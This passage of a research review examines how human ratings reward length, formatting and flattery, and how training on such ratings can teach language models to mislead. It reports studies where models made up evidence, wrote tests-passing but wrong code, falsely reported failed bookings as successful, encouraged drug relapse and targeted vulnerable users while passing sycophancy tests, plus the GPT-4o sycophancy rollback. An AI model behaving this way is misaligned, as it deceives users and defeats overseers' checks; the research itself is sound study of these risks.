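With $\beta_{\text{length}} = 0$, $\gamma = 4$ and $\delta = 1.5$, the analysis gives length a weight of 6 points, although no rater cares about length. A model that padded its answers would not get higher ratings from these raters.

### What PRISM participants rewarded

PRISM is a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first said how important seven qualities of a chatbot's answers were to them, including factuality, creativity and safety. They then held a median of six conversations each. Up to four models answered the opening question of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these answers, which came from 21 models and were rated by 1,396 people.

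They measured 12 features. Seven were text measures that stood in for the qualities in the survey, and the survey hadn't mentioned the other five. The table shows how many points a typical difference in each feature (one standard deviation among answers to the same question) added to the rating.

| Feature of the answer | Quality it stood in for | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | not in the survey | +5.56 |
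| Similarity to the question | helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | not in the survey | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | not in the survey | +1.93 |
| Freedom from cut-offs and repetition | good writing | +1.58 |
| Similarity to the rater's self-description | shared values | +0.83 |
| Phrases that introduce other viewpoints | range of views | +0.65 |
| Density of names and numbers | factuality | −0.51 |
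| Positive tone | not in the survey | +0.19 |
| Phrases of praise or validation | not in the survey | +0.09 |
| Varied vocabulary | creativity | −0.07 |
| Cautions and caveats | safety | +0.05 |

Length had the largest weight. The model that wrote the answer and the answer's screen position together explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding the five features the survey didn't mention raised this to 23.1%, and instead adding the seven text measures of what people said they valued raised it to 22.6%. The unmentioned features were therefore at least as strongly tied to the ratings as the text measures.

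But length was far from decisive. A participant's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation were typically 52 points apart, and all 12 features together raised the explained share only to 25.6%. In later turns, participants compared two answers from the same model, and a typical difference in length was associated with a 1.84-point difference in rating. Because both answers came from the same model, this smaller effect can't be explained by better models writing longer answers.

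The text measures were also poor stand-ins for some qualities. People found longer answers more factual, but didn't find answers dense with names and numbers noticeably more so. The number of caveats is a poor measure of whether advice is safe, so its tiny weight doesn't show that people were indifferent to safety.

Chen and colleagues therefore measured each quality another way, by how other participants had perceived each model, and this time people's priorities matched their ratings. Those who put safety above other qualities, for example, tended to favour models that other people perceived as safe. Each step up in a priority added an average of 0.85 points to the weight on the matching quality, compared with 0.00 for the text measures. The match disappeared when the researchers deliberately paired priorities with the wrong qualities. People apparently knew something about what they valued,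 but their priorities did little to predict how much they would reward a longer answer.

Participants whose comments in some conversations asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in others. Requests for longer answers were more common. The researchers' word-matching rules detected them from 24% of participants and requests for shorter answers from 7%, but the rules missed most requests of both kinds.

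People also differed in how much they rewarded length. The standard deviation between individuals was 0.17, which is large relative to the average weight of 0.23. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers the shorter of two otherwise similar answers.

Chen and colleagues also looked at experience with language models, which bears on exposure. They compared very familiar participants with less familiar ones, and those who used the models at least weekly with the rest. None of the differences was significant (the smallest p-value was 0.25). But they tested whether experienced people's priorities matched the text measures more closely, not whether experienced people rewarded length less, so the result neither supports nor contradicts the weighting link.

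Another of their tests faintly suggests that experience does not strongly change the weight people put on length. Letting the weights vary with people's demographics and AI experience made predictions of their other choices slightly worse, by 0.55 percentage points. A strong effect of experience should have improved the predictions, although the demographic variables may have added enough noise to hide a benefit.

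### The same people two years later

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited participants back in September 2025, and 530 took part. Since 2023, the share of this group who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%.

Participants asked a question and chose among answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. All four were versions of Llama, Meta's open model. One was unmodified, one was trained on everybody's PRISM ratings, and one had also learned to adapt to each person's ratings. The fourth received a written description of the participant in its instructions.

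Length still mattered, as each additional 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds that a participant would choose the answer. Participants would therefore choose an answer about 61% of the time over an otherwise equal one that was 100 characters shorter. Opening answers averaged only 262 to 355 characters, depending on the version, so another 100 characters left room for considerably more content.

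Participants chose the version that had adapted to them 31.8% of the time, the one trained on everybody's ratings 28.5%, the unmodified version 22.0%, and the one with the written description 17.7%. The two trained versions also wrote the longest answers. Adjusting for length shrank their advantage, though the adapted version kept part of its lead over the unmodified one.

An AI system then scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on each of four traits. With length and the other traits held constant, one more point for specificity, meaning concrete and tailored content, added 4.9 points to a participant's 0–100 rating. One more point for sycophancy added 2.3, and one for relationship-seeking added 1.1. Specificity, the trait closest to substance, had the largest weight, although nobody checked whether the specific content was correct. The sycophancy result suggests that counting stock phrases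 of praise, as in the earlier analysis, misses much of the flattery that people reward.

The fourth trait, opinionatedness, measured whether a chatbot took clear positions or hedged, and it had no effect on the ratings. This seems at odds with a 2024 finding by Hosking and co-authors, cited by Chen and colleagues, that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. The two results may be compatible, however, because an answer can sound assured without taking sides. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Singhal and co-authors that models trained to imitate human judgments favour longer answers.

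The follow-up shows that two years of growing chatbot use did not remove the preference for longer answers. It can't show whether the preference weakened, because the chatbots and the rating task had changed since 2023, and Kirk and colleagues did not compare frequent users with occasional ones. Participants also spent little time with these particular chatbots, since the whole experiment took 52 minutes on average.

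People's ratings also often differed from their behaviour. The chatbot they said they preferred was the one they spoke to first, or wrote to most, in only about 30–39% of cases. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the chatbots in the role of each participant, it favoured longer answers about as much as people did. It also ranked the first chatbot in its input best 45% of the time and the last one only 7% of the time, although the order was random.

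### Adjusting public rankings for style

The largest public collection of such judgments comes from Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. Visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. It ranks the models using the Bradley–Terry formula, with a score for each model instead of each answer.

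A dispute over style began when GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked near the top of ChatBotArena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reviews the model's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reports that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style, with many lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests.

The site's operators responded with a statistical adjustment, which they explain in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They added style to the formula, so that the probability of model A beating model B became

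$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}$$

The $\beta$ values are the models' scores, $z$ is the difference in style between the two answers, and $\gamma$ is the weight on style. For length, $z$ is the difference between the answers' token counts (tokens are pieces of words) divided by their sum, then rescaled. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore count as nearly equal, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different. The operators treated headings, lists and bold text the same way.

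The top model kept its place, but some others moved a long way.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Length had a weight of 0.249, while the largest formatting weight, for lists, was 0.031. When analysts leave length out, the weight for lists rises to 0.111, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. A feature's weight therefore depends on which other features the analysts include.

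In 2025 LMArena added tone and emoji to the adjustment. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that very enthusiastic answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The weights on tone were small compared with the weight on length, so much of that advantage may have come from other qualities of the models that write enthusiastically. Emoji had almost no effect.

An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that fell after this adjustment. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of its contests, added the publicly released version to the site and tightened their rules.

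*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) extended the criticism to how the site operated. It argues that some companies tested models privately and published only selected scores, and that they received more of the voting data than developers of open models, which let them fit their models to the Arena. Adjusting for length and formatting wouldn't solve this problem, because a developer with enough data can find other features that voters like. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators began in September 2025 to label scores "preliminary" for models that were tested anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive.

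Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found similar effects of style on a rival site, which asks people to compare two answers during their ordinary conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. Some of the rest were ties. Adjusting for length, formatting and loading time moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

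People also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they unconsciously took the wait as a sign of careful thought, much as people described the better small-talk robot's delay as thoughtful. Slower models may also have been better in ways the analysis did not measure.

The Arena's operators have since found that one adjustment does not suit every task. In August 2025 they went back to the unadjusted formula for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 they began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt an ongoing chat, and had to correct for two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the earlier replies came from a model by the same company.

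Arena also started ranking AI agents by what happens during their work, including whether users download the files, try again or express disapproval. These signals may reflect substance better than votes do, but they can mislead too. One of them rewarded a model for fixing a mistake after a user's correction, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed that measure in September 2026. Arena's *Product Changelog* reports that since July 2026 the site has also ranked models with reward models built on millions of past votes. These reward models could inherit any preference for length in those votes.

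### When length is part of the substance

Style adjustment assumes that style and substance can be separated, but a longer answer can cover an exception the tenant needs to know about. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a model that writes out its reasoning, which could make an answer both longer and more accurate. Removing the effect of length from the ranking would then penalise the model for useful reasoning.

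Several results from PRISM fit this objection. The researchers told the models to stay under 50 words, which left many answers little room for detail. Length mattered more when people wrote longer questions, which may need fuller answers, and when they asked about controversial topics, where a short answer might leave out a side. Dissatisfied users in the conversational search study described earlier also complained much more often about short answers than long ones.

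Experienced users also say they care about substance. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers for *From Feelings to Metrics*, 92% of whom used AI tools every day. When asked how they judged a model's output, 92% selected correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well it fitted their work. Clarity and fit are partly matters of style, but they can save a user time. However, these are stated priorities from a small, mostly technical group. PRISM participants' stated priorities revealed little about how they weighted length.

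The objection is a good reason not to treat every preference for length as an error, but it doesn't show that raters recognise which longer answers are better. In PRISM, longer answers seemed more factual to people, but the analysis didn't independently check whether they were. Public votes also lack this check, so these records can't establish or rule out the gap link for length.

An experiment could separate the possibilities by varying length and content independently. For the tenant's question, researchers could write a short answer with the right deadline, a short one with the wrong deadline, and a padded version of each. A fifth answer could use its extra words to explain a step the tenant needs. Raters would be rewarding length itself if they preferred the padded answers to the short ones with the same content, and the added explanation if they preferred only the fifth. Wu and Aji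 used a related design in *Style Over Substance*, where crowdworkers, experts and language models judged answers with deliberate flaws, including factual errors.

The researchers could also test the weighting link by randomly assigning some people to rate the answers immediately, others after using the chatbot for a month, and others after learning what happened to the deposit.

Existing records are poor evidence of what highly exposed raters reward, because few include a group of such raters or any way to identify one. Most early collections of human feedback have no stable user identifiers, as Kirk and colleagues point out, so analysts can't follow one person's judgments over time. About 70% of the votes in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* were the first in their session. On Scale AI's site, around 60% of participants made three or fewer comparisons, and people who made fewer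 than 20 supplied 95.3% of all comparisons.

PRISM identifies its participants, but six conversations per person are too few to measure an individual's preference for length. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, estimates from two halves of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.044. A reasonably reliable estimate, with a correlation of 0.7, would take roughly 150 conversations per person, according to a standard formula for combining repeated measurements.

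Comparing the average newcomer with the average veteran would need far fewer judgments from each person. But people who tire of long answers may stop using a chatbot, so it would be better to compare the same people's early and late votes on pairs of answers that a website chose at random.

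## Systems trained on judgments made with limited knowledge

Recorded ratings show what people rewarded in the past, but not how training on them affects a model, which is the subject of the training link. If training does make a model's output showier and less substantive, there are several possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

In the deposit case, the rater may have been unable to see the legal deadline. Another rater might have the statute open but only a minute to read it, or no practice in reading statutes. A third might be the tenant, who enjoys hearing that the landlord is in the wrong. Showing the rater more would help in the first case, and extra time or training would help in the second. Neither would help much with the tenant, who could read the whole statute and still prefer the flattering answer.

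### Stories, programs and hurried judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on imperfect rewards and tested whether people could still tell the models' right outputs from their wrong ones. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model got a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already settled which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

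The reading model was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained one copy with a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's verdicts on earlier arguments about such passages, and another with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to build a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The results of this crude rule correlated with individual judges' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two judges.

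For each task, new judges then evaluated outputs for 250 questions, without knowing which came from before training and which from after. For reading, 35 experienced freelancers had the full passage and three minutes per question. For programming, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per question and could run the code on their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

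| Reward used in training | Change in outputs judges approved | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose with training, but the model's outputs were hardly more often correct. When the model was trained on the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong more than half the time. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. The judges didn't slacken either, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs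 (558 seconds against 540).

The reading model made up evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and an argument might switch from supporting one answer to supporting the other. After training, the model used made-up statistics and selective quotations that fitted its chosen answer, and the flaws in its reasoning were harder to spot.

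Training made the programs harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate, named parts, so judges gave up on following the code and relied on their own tests. Incorrect programs often passed all of these tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version. Training had improved whatever the judge was likely to check, which here was test results rather than appearance.

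For the people in this experiment, the best explanation is a lack of time or skill. The reading judges had everything they needed on the screen, but 5,000 tokens is about 3,700 words, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. They had no stake in the answer, and they had a reason to resist a pleasing answer because they were paid extra for accuracy.

### Two tests or all of them

Wen and colleagues also trained models on a correct reward. The reading model received it only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing all the tests. Judges then evaluated the results on 160 of the original questions.

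This time the outputs became correct more often. Approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the judges' acceptance of wrong outputs increased far less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, training had not rewarded good arguments, so the arguments were generally unconvincing and judges often said they were unsure. On the programming task, judges became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better.

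The cleanest test of the training link would train copies of one model on judgments that differ only in how much the grader saw, and the two programming runs come close to this. In one run the grader ran all the tests, and in the other it ran two, out of an average of 34 (about 6%). The copy trained on the two-test grades learned to mislead without learning to program better. This is the experiment's best evidence for the training link, although no person graded either run and the two-test rule stands in for a hurried judge.

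### The missing story

The reading results are less well supported. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the experiment's code and found what they consider major bugs, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026).

The reward models scored arguments about a passage without having access to it, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. The model in training received only the opening of each passage, because the code cut it off after 482 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut passages with the full ones, it judged that 86–88% of the questions had become impossible to answer with certainty. Without the rest of the passage, a model can't do much better than guess and defend the guess. In Chandna and colleagues' reproduction of the original run, the model chose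 the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated the run that used the general reward, with both the model and the reward model reading the full story. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

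A further run kept the newer model and instructions but removed the story again. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the story improved accuracy a great deal, but its absence alone doesn't explain why the original model got slightly worse at the task. The newer model or the new instructions must also have made a difference. Because the run removed the story from both the model's input and the judge's, the comparison doesn't show how much a better-informed judge contributes by itself.

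*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team says that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. The team left the passage out of the task-specific reward model's input on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long article against every answer.

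The reply is reasonable about the judge, since some raters never open the source document, and Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 weren't expected to check many facts. It is much less convincing about the model, because a chatbot that answers questions about a document normally gets to read it. The 2024 paper also describes its methods as "standard, innocuous practices". A list of training inputs in its appendix leaves out the passage for the task-specific reward model, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission or mention the cut passages.

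The bug in the training code doesn't change the human result, which is that people who had the full passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. A reward assigned without access to the facts can therefore produce arguments that also fool people who have that access, at least when those people are in a hurry. The evidence no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF does this, or the reported size of the effect on the reading task. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups and used no human judges, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining wrong answers are more persuasive than before.

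The programming result has held up better, although nobody seems to have repeated it with its faults fixed. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the critics write in the LessWrong version that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. Some doubt remains because there were only ten judges, and the rise in individual error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049).

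### Newer models and readers who see only the message

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty readers with different roles, who compared two messages at a time and chose one without seeing the description, biography or article behind them. The researchers then trained each model on the messages that most readers preferred, and in one version also on the readers' written reasons. GPT-4o checked the trained models' new messages against the sources for false claims and other harmful content.

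Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. With the more elaborate training method, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing false claims rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Both exceptions were in Llama's posts, where the share with false claims fell from 7.8% to 6.6% in one comparison and 5.5% in the other.

The readers had nothing to check a claim against, which fits the explanation that they saw too little, but the results fit it less well. When Qwen trained on the sales pitches readers preferred, its win rate rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet misrepresentation rose by more than half, from 0.9% to 1.4% of pitches. If the readers were rewarding the false claims, the pitches should have won more often. Some of the increase in misrepresentation may come from further training itself, which can weaken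 a model's earlier habits whatever the reward.

El and Zou also showed Llama's product pitches to real people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This confirms that the simulated readers' preferences carry over to people to some extent. Misleading pitches made up less than 3% of the total, so the result doesn't show that people were choosing those.

### Training on users' approval

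Paid raters and simulated readers judge conversations they took no part in. A developer can instead train a system on the approval of its users, who know what they wanted.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this with simulated users who gave a thumbs up or down. (Carroll, who is also one of the critics of the reading experiment, doesn't doubt the general risk.) In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool fails where the user can't see it. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. This is deceptive inflation as defined in the formal models, and it supports the explanation that the judge saw too little.

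In another scenario, users told a chatbot therapist that they longed to do something harmful, such as return to a drug, and approved of replies that encouraged them, so the model learned to encourage them. In a third, users asked political questions, and the model learned to agree with even their most extreme views. Both cases fit the flattery explanation, because the users saw everything on the screen and got what they wanted.

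The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such replies, but a small number can be enough. When only 2% of the simulated therapy users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found nothing unusual.

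Williams and colleagues used another model as an outside judge to remove harmful conversations before training, which helped only partly. In the booking scenario, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which was harder for the judge to recognise as a fault.

They also point to an advantage of using raters who are outside the conversation. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will score its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, whereas a user reveals their weaknesses during the conversation.

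### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta has run a similar experiment on real users. Its chatbot's users can leave a heart on a reply, and do so about once in a thousand replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They combined it with two others, one for helpfulness, based on expert raters' choices, and one for safety. They trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model identically except for the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety were always 0.7 and 0.3. Each copy then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

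| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The two copies trained on hearts wrote more cheerfully, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Their replies did not get longer, because the researchers had taken care to keep the reward model from favouring length.

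Training can make a cue lose its meaning, as it did with the goodbyes. In the recorded conversations, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so a goodbye was a fair sign that the conversation had gone well. Training then rewarded the goodbye itself, and the copy with the highest weight sometimes answered gibberish with a goodbye and did so again on the next turn.

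Of these experiments, this one most directly tests the training link using real people's approval. The increase in show is clear. The evidence for less substance is weaker, because the helpfulness score comes from a model of experts' preferences and nobody checked whether users got worse advice. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness mostly went together. They attribute the drop in helpfulness to competition between goals, since training for hearts leaves less training for the others.

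Hearts were still somewhat informative, since among new users a ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. The gains were also largest in role-play, relationship support and casual company, where a cheerful tone may be part of what people came for. The case supports a mild form of the third explanation, in which users had seen the whole reply and liked being treated warmly.

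### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The same kind of signal contributed to a public failure in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, and began to withdraw it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

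OpenAI's update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

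Changes that are harmless individually can together lead a system to reward flattery over honesty. Suppose an honest answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the main signal but loses by 2 points on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and 20% on the ratings, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If one change lowers the main signal's weight to 70%, the honest answer still leads by 0.1. A second change of the same size puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. A developer who tested either change separately would have found the honest answer still ahead.

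Before OpenAI released the update, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update based on the users' reactions, a decision it now calls wrong.

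The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises reporting by *The New York Times* that describes a clearer warning than OpenAI's own account does. According to that reporting, the team responsible for the model's tone had found this version too sycophantic, but it had won the user tests because people came back more often. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts agree that experienced testers had misgivings and that the company gave more weight to users' reactions.

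The thumbs ratings can't be the whole explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that company leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who had had incredible conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI also hasn't published a comparison with a model that had the same update without the new signal. Meta's experiment comes closest to that comparison, and its result points the same way.

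Among the three explanations, flattery fits best, because users could read every word they were approving. Brief exposure may have added to the problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That remedy works only if people tire of flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial gives some reason to doubt that they do, since participants rated the sycophantic chatbot higher throughout. If people did return more often to the withdrawn version, counting return visits would have made the problem worse.

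The expert testers had practice in judging models and a written standard to judge them by. Their role was also different because they weren't asking for personal advice. Any of these differences could explain why they noticed a problem that the test users' ratings didn't reveal.

Users' tastes also varied. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reports that people mocked the April version of GPT-4o for "cartoonish" flattery. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, users complained within hours that it was cold compared with GPT-4o. The people who complain in public may differ from those who click the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and someone can miss a warm tone without wanting false praise.

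### How far the older results carry over

The models in the reading and programming experiments were small and weak even by 2024 standards. A model that can't answer a question can get a higher reward only by bluffing better, while a more capable model can also get it by being right. The repaired reading experiment illustrates this. The 2024 error rates are therefore a poor estimate for current systems on tasks they can do. Models still have an incentive to bluff when a question is too hard for them and the judge can't check the answer. Better models should face fewer such questions, but they may also bluff more convincingly.

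Training has also changed. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, relies heavily on rewards for checkable outcomes and uses a learned reward model in a separate stage. For programming, checkable rewards remove much of the weakness of a judge who runs only two tests, provided that the tests used for the reward are thorough.

Training on outcomes doesn't remove padding. In *Rufus-Air*, the model's replies grew longer during the earlier stages, including the training on outcomes, without becoming correspondingly more useful. The developers then used the learned reward model and a length penalty to make replies more concise. Wordiness can therefore arise without a hurried human judge, and a reward model built on preferences can help reduce it. The recipe uses an existing reward model rather than collecting new human judgments, so any blind spots in that model remain.

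## Experiments that give judges more information or different instructions

The rater in the deposit example never learns whether the tenant got the money back. A developer could wait and ask again later, but this might take months, and some tenants would lose money by following bad advice. In *RLHS*, Kaiqu Liang and four co-authors propose a substitute called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A language model simulates what the user would do after the conversation and the outcome, and the judge sees this simulation before giving a rating.

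### A forecast that the answer can influence

Anyone who rates advice before acting on it is forecasting how well it will turn out, and the advice itself is often their main evidence. Training on such forecasts therefore favours answers that make people too optimistic. Slightly simplified, Liang and colleagues compare two ways of valuing a conversation:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(s \mid z)}\,[U(s, z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W(s)}\,[U(s, z)]$$

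Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as a television's resolution, $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and $U$ is the value of what follows when the user acts. An immediate rating averages over the user's beliefs, $b$, which the chatbot has just influenced. A hindsight rating averages over the beliefs of a simulator, $P_W$, which hasn't read the conversation. What the chatbot said affects the hindsight rating only through what the user goes on to do.

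Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, and the one for sale has a 10% chance of being 8K. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot confidently calls the television 8K, the customer may be 95% sure that it is and expect a value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 from buying it. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a value of 0, so a customer who rates the answers immediately prefers the false one. With a simulator's estimate of 10%, the expected value of buying is −0.8, so the honest answer is rated higher.

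The simulator's estimate can be wrong and still favour the honest answer. If it put the chance at 30%, the purchase would be worth −0.4, and the false answer would score higher only if the estimate were above 50%. A more confident tone can raise the customer's estimate but not the simulator's.

Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how far ahead the judge has to see. It assumes that the reward at each step lies between fixed limits, that each step counts for less than the one before by a factor $\gamma$, and that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula. If the judge sees $N$ steps of consequences, the unseen remainder can change the difference in value between two runs by at most

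$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The theorem does not account for simulator errors, and it assumes that the judge values the consequences correctly.

### A shopping assistant trained on consequences

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that help people choose products, restaurants or online courses. In the shopping version, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, but the customer had to ask about the features. The chatbots were Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 played the customer, simulated the consequences and chose the better of two conversations, so no human ratings went into the training. The researchers collected 11,000 such choices for each task.

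In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

The researchers scored each purchase against the customer's requirement and called the score true utility. In another case, the customer required 8K resolution. Two televisions had it, at $1,438 and $1,860, and a third, at $1,010, had no stated resolution. Buying the cheaper 8K model scored 1, and buying the more expensive one scored 1,438 ÷ 1,860, or 0.77. Buying nothing would have scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature −1. The table gives the averages for the Llama 2 shopping assistant, with satisfaction rescaled to the same range of −1 to 1.

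| Ratings used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| after consequences simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| after consequences simulated by the chatbot's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings pleased its simulated customers, but they would have been better off buying nothing. In the hindsight runs, the judge learned only about the product the customer had bought, as a real buyer usually would.

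The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the two Llama 3 shopping assistants. Each person received a requirement in one of ten scenarios, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
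|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returns | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings differed by only 0.05 points, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.28. A company that tested both chatbots on customers' immediate satisfaction would have found no clear difference between them, although one was steering people towards products they didn't want. Giving the raters one extra fact after the purchase revealed the difference.

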